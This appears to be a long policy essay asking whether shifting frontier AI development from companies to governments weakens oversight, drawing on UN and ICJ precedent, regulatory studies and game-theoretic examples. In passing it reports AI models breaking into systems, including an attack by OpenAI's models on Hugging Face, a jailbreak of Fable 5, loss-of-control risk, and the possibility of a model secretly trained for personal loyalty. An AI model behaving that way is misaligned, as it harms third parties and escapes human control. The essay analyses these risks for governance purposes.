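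The best-known threat to move came in May 2023, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. The EU adopted the Act the following year, and OpenAI stayed. A company can easily make such a threat, but leaving the EU would mean giving up a very large market. Small countries have more reason to worry about these threats, and even the EU may have been easier to influence while it was still negotiating the Act.

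Governments can spread lenient rules too. Abiri reports that the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate and threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements. An ally that gives in may be responding to US power over trade or defence rather than to any company's wishes.

### Amodei's outline and its critics

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for limits on 30 November 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles. He rejects a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

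Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the proposed rules. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. It might do this by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. The law would also moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

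For that last purpose, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. An agency would hold back any model that crossed a threshold without matching safeguards. The government could also block training and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Parekh calls the combination close to a "license to train". It would give the government the power to stop development as well as release, which the interventions of mid-2026 lacked. OpenAI's essay of the same day, by contrast, included no government role or means of enforcement.

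Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to develop the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 60 and 14 days in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock object that this is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. If the forecasting model is right, a country more than about four months ahead could impose the 60-day wait alone and keep its lead.

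Amodei wants to protect that lead by other means. He would combine regulation at home with bans on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection for model weights. He thinks democracies can safely slow down only if they also slow China down, so rivalry shapes even a leading proposal for regulation.

Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones can, and Anthropic already does some of what it wants the law to require. But rules for frontier models would apply mainly to the few companies that build them, and a company seeking protection from competitors would not obviously ask for the government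 to have the power to halt its training. The charge fits Anthropic's October draft better than the November outline. It fits the Accord, which Sacks praised, at least as well, because the companies set the Accord's standards and nobody enforces them.

The political scientist Dave Karpf had already raised a different objection in September, in reply to an earlier essay by Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that the industry needs regulation, but he argues that Amodei should not design it because Anthropic was then ahead in the race, was preparing to go public, and could revise its commitments whenever they got in its way. Unlike Sacks, who argues against the legislation, Karpf wants other people to write it. Noah (2026) takes a similar view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*.

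Karpf's more specific criticism is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. They would not be independent if the money came from the AI industry or its investors, and if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. The November outline deals with the first point by making access compulsory, and Amodei now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The outline does less about pay. A legislature could address that by funding evaluators through a levy on the companies and restricting moves into the industry.

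The new Congress could take up these ideas in January, but Trump can veto whatever it passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan said Republicans may cooperate now that they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

### Restraint as a judgement

A government may decline to regulate because it thinks early rules would miss the real dangers, protect established companies or delay useful products, and not because it has given in to anyone. Even Amodei conceded in June that good policies had been hard to design before AI's radical effects arrived. The summer's events support some of this caution. Khan complained that the administration's improvised controls had caused an "almost complete moratorium on new releases", and the models the administration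 shut off included one that organisations were using for defence.

An unused power can still be a check if the government would use it in time. The administration went from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory order within ten days in June, which shows that reluctance can end quickly. Its later behaviour is less reassuring, because it shut down Fable 5, reportedly for fear of a China-linked group, but answered the break-ins by companies' own models with the Accord. The government may act more readily when a foreign rival might gain than when the danger comes from a developer's carelessness. Two episodes are too few to show this, and Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may explain part of the difference.

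### How one race feeds the other

The race between firms and the race between states are linked. If the US government leaves its AI companies alone for fear of falling behind China, those companies move faster, which gives the Chinese government a reason to go easier on its own companies.

So premise 2 is only partly true. Governments can stop the firms on their territory, and sometimes do, but they become less willing to as they grow more afraid of one another, at least where slowing a firm would slow the country. Keeping AI development in private hands therefore preserves less of a check than the simple contrast between firms and states implies. If states were less rivalrous, governments would have one less reason to leave companies alone, but the companies would still have influence over their regulators.

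## Is there really no authority over states?

Premise 3 is that states in an AI race have no authority above them comparable to the government above a firm. International bodies do have formal authority over states, but they usually have less power to enforce it. The UN Security Council can give orders that every member state has promised to obey, and the UN also has a court, so the premise looks false on paper. Enforcement is weakest when the disobedient state is a great power.

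### The Security Council

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently on the fifteen-member Security Council. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. All members agree in Article 25 of the United Nations Charter to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. On questions of peace and security, the Assembly can only make recommendations.

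The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. It must first determine that something threatens or has broken the peace. It can then order members to cut off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender, and it can use force if those measures are inadequate. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but this does not limit Chapter VII enforcement. The Council could therefore declare a government's AI program a threat to the peace and order the government to shut it down. It has given sweeping orders before, as in Resolution 1540 (2004), which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists.

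An enforcement order from the UN Security Council needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not on enforcement under Chapter VII. So the United States could veto an order to close an American data centre, and China could veto an order to close a Chinese one. Either could also veto an order against a friendly state.

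The Council also has no army. In Article 43, members promised to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" that would put forces at its disposal, but eighty years later they have not concluded any. The Council therefore relies on states that volunteer their forces. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it authorised members to use force, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out. That came close to law enforcement, but Iraq had no veto, no permanent member was willing to use one on its behalf, and the states that fought had their own reasons for doing so.

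### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can consent to a single case, or accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance through a treaty or a general declaration.

Nicaragua relied on declarations of this last kind when it sued the United States in April 1984. It complained about American support for the Contras, rebels fighting its left-wing government, and about the mining of its harbours. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* gives the history of the case. In May 1984 the Court told the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports while the case went on. That November it held that it had jurisdiction, because Nicaragua had made a declaration in 1929 and the United States in 1946. The US government,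 which had argued against jurisdiction, announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part, and later that year gave notice that it was withdrawing its declaration.

The Court continued the case without the United States. On 27 June 1986 it ruled that the United States had illegally intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, used force against it, infringed its sovereignty and interrupted peaceful shipping. It also ruled that the United States had a duty to stop immediately and to pay reparations.

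Under Article 94 of the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua brought a complaint to the Council in July, and the United States vetoed the resulting draft resolution. The Nicaraguan ambassador, Nora Astorga (1986), then invoked Article 94 and requested an emergency meeting about American non-compliance in *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*. The draft that followed called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*, and the United States vetoed it too. Both times, eleven members voted in favour, three abstained and only the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986*.

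In November the General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to urge the United States to comply, but had no power to compel it. Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991, under a new government on better terms with Washington, and never received any compensation.

Anthropic obeyed the order of June 2026 before arguing against it. The United States, by contrast, withdrew from the proceedings after it had argued and lost. A company that walked out of its own trial would lose by default, and court officers could seize its assets.

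The Court is more effective with states that cannot block enforcement or that want the dispute settled. In 1994, for example, Libya withdrew its troops from a strip of desert within months of a ruling that the land belonged to Chad. The permanent members have been more careful about what they submit to the Court. Britain is the only one with a general declaration still in force, and in 2017 it excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent. A state that saw advanced AI as the key to its security would probably want a similar exclusion.

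### Leaving a treaty

States accept treaty duties voluntarily, and many treaties include terms for withdrawal. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state may withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections of its nuclear sites. It suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. Lawyers still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid. The legal question made little practical difference, because North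 Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Within a week, the Security Council voted unanimously under Chapter VII to impose sanctions and order North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and retract its withdrawal. North Korea disobeyed and has since tested five more bombs. The sanctions have cost it a great deal, but the Council did not stay united. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

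In some ways this case is stronger evidence against an authority over states than Nicaragua's, because North Korea is poor and has no veto. The Council had the right to give the order and used most of its peaceful means of enforcing it, but North Korea was willing to accept the consequences. A government that believed its survival depended on AI might make the same choice.

Great powers can usually leave treaties without any argument about dates. In December 2001, the United States gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia could only object. A company can also leave a country whose laws it dislikes, but it then comes under another country's laws, whereas a state that leaves a treaty has one fewer duty. Most states still comply with most of their treaties, for reasons that have little to do with enforcement.

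### Military exemptions in AI law

The bodies described so far could at least claim a right to give a great power orders about AI, but the two best-known sets of binding international rules on AI give no such right over military projects.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. A private company's targeting software for an army is therefore exempt, but a ministry's chatbot for taxpayers is not. If a government took over a civilian AI project, the Act would still apply if the government went on offering the model to the European public, but not if it made the project purely military.

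The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the EU and Britain signed on the first day, but China had not taken part in the negotiations. Unusually, the convention mainly targets governments. Each party must apply its rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI used by public authorities, but has more choice about how to deal with private companies. However, under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

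So if a government moved frontier AI development into its defence ministry, neither text would cover it. Other law would still apply to the ministry, including the laws of war and the UN Charter's ban on using force, but those rules concern what a state does to others, not whether it may train a dangerous model at home.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to "the non-military domain". The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. They publish an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and briefs on particular subjects. They have no power to inspect a laboratory, demand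 documents or tell a government what to do. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Its co-chairs write a summary, but the meeting does not adopt rules.

The UN General Assembly's separate *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers the design, testing and use of military AI but excludes civilian AI. This division is awkward for frontier models because the same model can write a company's software and find weaknesses in a rival state's networks.

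The United States opposed even these modest bodies. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. When the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. She called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to regulate technologies that would decide the strategic competition of this century, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, but no Assembly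 vote could have made the United States follow the panel's advice.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has nevertheless been blunt. In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. In September it published its first brief, on the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In the UN, collective security is the responsibility of the Security Council, where the United States and China both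 have vetoes.

The first full Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries by the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. Their summary, as excerpted in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, offers the UN as a "distinctive convening platform", which is a long way from an authority. (ODET is the UN's office for digital technologies.)

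*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of the governments' statements by three legal scholars, found very little in them about a forum to stop AI development from endangering peace or security. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the most promising subject. That is a reasonable priority for countries with few chips and engineers, but it means most of the governments at the meeting were asking for more AI, so a majority of states would not necessarily support restraint. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

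### States that do have a superior

Premise 3 is false of some states. The EU's Court of Justice issues binding judgments against the EU's 27 members and can fine those that disobey. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body that threatened judges' independence. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland abolished the body the following year, though it was also under other pressure to do so.

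That is authority by the definition used here. But it has the same gap as the AI Act, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A member can also leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020.

Strong states command weaker ones too. The political scientist David Lake argued in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that his colleagues had mistaken the absence of a world government for the absence of any authority between states. In his account, a dominant state provides protection and order, and a subordinate state gives up some of its freedom in return. If the bargain lasts, the subordinate state comes to see the dominant state's commands as legitimate, within limits.

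Lake measured American authority over other countries' security by the number of US troops stationed there and by whether a country had allies that the United States did not share. He measured economic authority by whether a country tied its currency to the dollar and how much it depended on American trade. He found that countries under more American authority by these measures spent less of their income on defence and were more likely to join wars led by the United States.

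Authority is hard to distinguish from power in this evidence. A country with an American garrison can save money on its own army whether or not it thinks Washington has any right to command it, and it may join an American war because it fears losing the garrison. Lake's measures detect dependence more reliably than they detect a sense of obligation. This may not matter much in practice for AI. If a government relies on American troops and American chips, Washington can probably persuade it to stop a dangerous project, whatever its reason for obeying.

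### Order without a government

Other scholars accept that nobody stands above states but deny that this matters as much as premise 3 implies. Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society when they recognise common interests, consider themselves bound by common rules, and work together through shared institutions. By institutions he meant long-standing practices more than organisations, and he listed five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the special role of the great powers. States that had never had a common ruler had still exchanged ambassadors and made treaties for centuries.

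Bull thought it was a mistake to assume that states need a government just because individuals do, and much of the history supports him. But two of the five institutions he credited with keeping order among states are war and management by the great powers. If one of those powers is building the dangerous technology, the remaining sources of order are its own restraint and its rivals' resistance.

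Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), which directly challenged Kenneth Waltz. Wendt argued that anarchy alone does not lead states to rely on self-help. Two states meeting for the first time have no particular reason to expect an attack. Each interprets and responds to the other's gestures, and over many rounds they learn to treat one another as enemies or as something better. He later pointed out that the United States worries less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones. The weapons are similar and anarchy is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the governments see one another.

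The same is true of AI. Google DeepMind is based in London, and American officials do not describe the British government as a rival that must not be allowed to win. Wendt's account also explains how a race could begin by mistake, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known reply in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Realists hold that the distribution of power explains most of what states do. A government can count another's weapons, but it cannot be certain of the other's intentions, and even if it knows them, they may change with the next leader. A state that wrongly trusts a friend has nobody to call for help. Great powers therefore seek as much power as they can safely get, even if none of them wants a war.

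The disagreement depends largely on how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival too much. If the rival would gain only a few months or a few markets, the state could recover, so it can risk finding out whether the rival is friendly, and habits of cooperation have time to develop. If the first country to build much more capable AI could dominate the others for good, a state might not recover from even one mistake, and Mearsheimer's reasoning becomes hard to reject. Nobody yet knows which is true of AI, and officials who believe permanent dominance is possible will behave as Mearsheimer predicts even if they are wrong.

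Bull and Wendt show that the lack of an authority over states need not produce a race. This is a reason to doubt how much danger follows from step 4 of the argument, but not a reason to reject premise 3, because neither of them has found such an authority.

### Which states the premise fits

The premise that no authority exists over governments would be badly overstated if the leading AI developers were in, say, Poland, South Korea and the Gulf states. Poland is subject to the EU's court in many matters, South Korea depends on American protection, and the Gulf states' large data centres run mostly on American chips. None of these countries has a veto in the Security Council.

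The leading AI states are the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and neither depends on a stronger state for protection. Each has legal duties to other states and can retaliate if the other breaches its duties, but it does so as an equal, not as a superior authority. Talks between the two governments can change what they agree to do, but they don't place either government under a higher authority.

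Authority over second-tier states could still limit how many states join the AI race. Washington could probably stop an ally from starting a reckless AI program, and the EU could stop a civilian one in a member state. But the United States, which is best placed to discipline the others, is also one of the two leaders, and it has an interest in slowing its competitors whether or not their work is dangerous.

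## Does moving AI development from firms to governments remove a check?

Moving AI development from firms to a government removes a check if that government would have stopped a reckless firm but would not stop a reckless project of its own. How much this matters depends on how often the government would have stopped the firm. Officials who fear a foreign rival may leave their companies alone, in which case the move removes little of the check. A government project could also reduce the number of developers racing one another, which might make up for a weaker check.

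### A race with and without a regulator

A small game shows what a regulator contributes. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or go fast. The scores are invented, and A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A scores 5 by going fast and only 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A scores 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. So A should go fast whatever B does, and so should B. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

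Now suppose A and B are firms under the same government, which penalises fast development. A firm that goes fast has a 50% chance of a penalty of 5, which lowers its payoff by 2.5 on average. Going fast is now worth 2.5 against a careful rival and −1.5 against a fast one. Being careful is still worth 3 and 0, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The penalty has this effect only if it is fairly likely. If the penalty is 5, its probability must exceed 40% for a firm to do best by being careful whatever its rival does. Between 20% and 40%, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. Below 20%, both firms go fast, as they would with no regulator, and are occasionally penalized.

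If A and B are states, nobody above them can impose the penalty. Each may still fear the other's retaliation, or hope to keep its cooperation in later rounds, but neither can count on a third party to punish a rival that goes fast.

The firms' government may itself be racing another state, in which case the table applies to the two governments as it did to the firms. If the rival state is going fast, a government that slows its own firms lowers its score from 1 to 0. It may therefore never impose the penalty, and firms that expect this will behave as if they had no government above them.

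### What a transfer would cost

The size of the check lost in a transfer is the chance that the government would have stopped a dangerous firm minus the chance that it would stop an equally dangerous project of its own. To stop either, the government has to find out about the danger, be willing to act and be able to enforce its decision. The percentages below are again invented.

| Developer | Government finds out | Is then willing to act | Is then able to stop it | Overall chance |
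|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, mild rivalry between states | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| Government project, mild rivalry | 90% | 20% | 100% | 18% |
| Firm, intense rivalry | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| Government project, intense rivalry | 90% | 5% | 100% | 4.5% |

The transfer causes a loss of 6 percentage points under mild rivalry but only 3.5 under intense rivalry, because in an intense rivalry the government was unlikely to stop the firm anyway. People who worry most about a race between states therefore have less reason to think that private development preserves a working check. They might reply that a power the government rarely uses is still worth keeping for emergencies.

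The result depends heavily on how much less willing a government is to stop its own project than a company's. A government should know more about its own laboratory than about a company's, and it would not have to fight its own laboratory in court. If it were willing to stop its own project 30% of the time instead of 20%, the overall chance under mild rivalry would be 27%, and the transfer would slightly strengthen the check. The case against a transfer therefore holds only if governments are much more lenient with themselves than with companies.

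### Public bodies under environmental law

Nobody has been able to observe how a government treats its own frontier AI project, but many American public bodies have to obey the same environmental laws as private companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Its air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants, 11% of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them government-owned, from 2000 to 2011. Its water data cover 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013.

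They chose these facilities because a public hospital and a private one do much the same work under the same rules. Their models adjusted for the year, the US state, and differences such as size, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment. The compliance figures below are relative to the average rate.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
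|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No (p = 0.18) |

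Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. For both kinds of air violation, the gap between public and private facilities was about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is even weaker, since it rests mainly on the result for fines.

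They attribute the pattern to different incentives. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. The company may also lose business or investors after a violation. A regulator that fines a public body takes money from the taxpayers it is supposed to protect, and it can't close the body down. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could not credibly threaten to shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost in court over the damage its Tellico Dam would do to an endangered species, and then won an exemption from Congress.

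The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded from such cases in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." They thought that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily operations in private hands. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a press release about the later study, is more cautious, mentioning privatisation as one possible remedy alongside stronger incentives and more help for public bodies.

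If the findings carried over directly to AI, they would be only a weak argument against a transfer. If a government were a fifth less willing than a firm to stop its own project, matching the gap in fines, its willingness in the invented example under mild rivalry would fall from 60% to 48%, but its better knowledge of the project would raise the overall chance of stopping it to 43%. However, most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, which are separate from the federal agency that sets the rules. A president with an AI project would control the project and most of the officials who might inspect it, and could cite national security.

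### The Atomic Energy Commission

The American nuclear program is a closer comparison. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the work of the Manhattan Project, including building bombs. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and also made the commission responsible for promoting the new industry and regulating its safety.

The commission also tested bombs in Nevada while assuring people downwind that the fallout posed little danger. No separate safety regulator could overrule it. Congress apologised to the victims in 1990 and set up a compensation scheme.

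Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission argued that it was lax about reactor safety because it wanted the civilian nuclear industry to grow. By the early 1970s, the critics included some of the commission's own safety researchers. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission, giving the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and research to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

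When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it separated the promoter of commercial reactors from their regulator, but it did much less to separate the two roles for weapons. The Department of Energy still oversaw nuclear safety at its own weapons plants. Congress added an independent safety board in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. *Regulating Government*, by Davies and Probst, called the department's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country.

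So the same government accepted an independent regulator for private uses of the technology but mostly supervised the military uses itself. One case cannot show that an AI project would go the same way. The early weapons program had the excuse of a frightening rival, but an AI project would probably have that excuse too.

The Commerce Department already has a mild form of the old commission's double role. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a July 2025 order to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models, to allies. The department runs that export program, and it also cut foreigners off from Fable 5.

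### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought that private companies could not keep their models from Chinese spies, and that a technology as militarily important as superintelligence should be under a public chain of command, constrained by a constitution and courts, rather than under a company's chief executive. He also hoped that a government with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and could offer China a deal.

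The number of developers may be the strongest consideration in favor of moving AI development to the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three American firms each have a 20% chance of building something dangerous, and that the government would stop 24% of the dangerous projects. On average, 0.46 dangerous projects would go ahead. If a single government project replaced them, with the same 20% chance of being dangerous and an 18% chance of being stopped if it were, the average would fall to 0.16. The transfer would make things worse only if the government's project had more than about a 56% chance of being dangerous, almost three times the chance for any one firm.

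Merging the firms into a single project could be dangerous, because the project would have all their chips and researchers and might reach hazardous abilities sooner. A merger would also do nothing about Chinese developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that teams inside a single project may still race one another, and that regulation could slow several firms down without merging them.

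A government project would also have less reason to rush for profit. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the American left to go further. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the government to seize AI companies from the "oligarchs" who own them, and warns that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. But if the federal government simply confiscated the companies, the same security agencies could end up with their models. The desire for profit also sometimes encourages caution, as Konisky and Teodoro argue.

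Better security is a more straightforward benefit, at least against criminals and small states. A government can use its intelligence services to protect a laboratory. Forethought expects models to be harder to steal from a single project, but it also expects China to try harder to steal them, so it is unsure whether the risk of Chinese theft would fall.

If the US government ran the only American AI project, it could also negotiate over it directly. It could promise China a six-month pause and keep that promise by instructing its own staff, whereas at present it would need a law or the agreement of several companies. But it could restart the project secretly just as easily. Forethought also points out that if a government merges its AI projects in order to beat China, it may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if the merger has given it a longer lead.

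### Who would notice a problem?

Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to find faults in one another's products. Amazon, which found the jailbreak in Fable 5, also sells AI models. Forethought counts the loss of such outsiders among the main drawbacks of a single project. If the project's staff secretly trained a model to be loyal to a particular person, for example, there might be nobody outside the project with the skill and access to discover it.

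Forethought's biggest worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Separate companies are at least partly independent of the government, but a single project would bring the president and the developer close to being one centre of power. It would also have no commercial reason to share its best models with others. Congress could write safeguards into the project's charter, but officials could ignore or repeal these more easily than they could abolish a competitor. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

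This worry differs from a race to the bottom on safety, because a perfectly cautious national project might still help a president stay in office illegally. But the absence of anyone able to say no causes both problems, so a second developer that the government does not own can help with both.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control more broadly. It treats proposals to manage or own AI centrally as the latest version of a demand made in every technological revolution. That history is a reason for suspicion, but it cannot settle the matter, because AI may be more dangerous than earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons were a government monopoly from the start, and few people would rather have left them to the market.

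A project run by several governments might keep some of the benefits of merging while leaving somebody able to object. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project to build AGI could grow into something like a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it than a company or a single state. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes under a temporary agreement, and outsiders would get major benefits and credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Partners with real votes could refuse to go along with a reckless plan, but they would have less influence if one member owned most of the chips and could carry on alone.

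### Four scenarios

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
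- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. This scenario draws on Aschenbrenner and Amodei.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little government interference.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

They rate the risks in each scenario as follows. "Lock-in" means that bad values or a bad regime become permanent.

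| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Moving from the Light-Touch scenario to a US National Project is close to moving AI development from firms to a government. According to Barnett and Scher, this would make misuse less likely, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but it would raise the risks of war and lock-in. The risk of losing control of AI would remain high. Their account suggests that companies and governments are both likely to fail to keep AI under control, and that who owns a laboratory matters less than whether anyone can stop it.

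These ratings are judgements, and three grades are too coarse to show whether a national project would be a little safer or a little more dangerous than private companies. Someone who thinks researchers could make superintelligence safe with an extra year would rate the national project more favourably, since its lead might give them that year. Barnett and Scher credit the national project with being able to put safeguards in place centrally. They prefer the halt but admit it would be hard to achieve.

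### Forty-three simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies, usually from the United States and China. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort. It may keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, and if a team finishes the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

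*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all of the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent danger, although many players knew about AI safety and had spent the game talking about it. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, and those games often went better.

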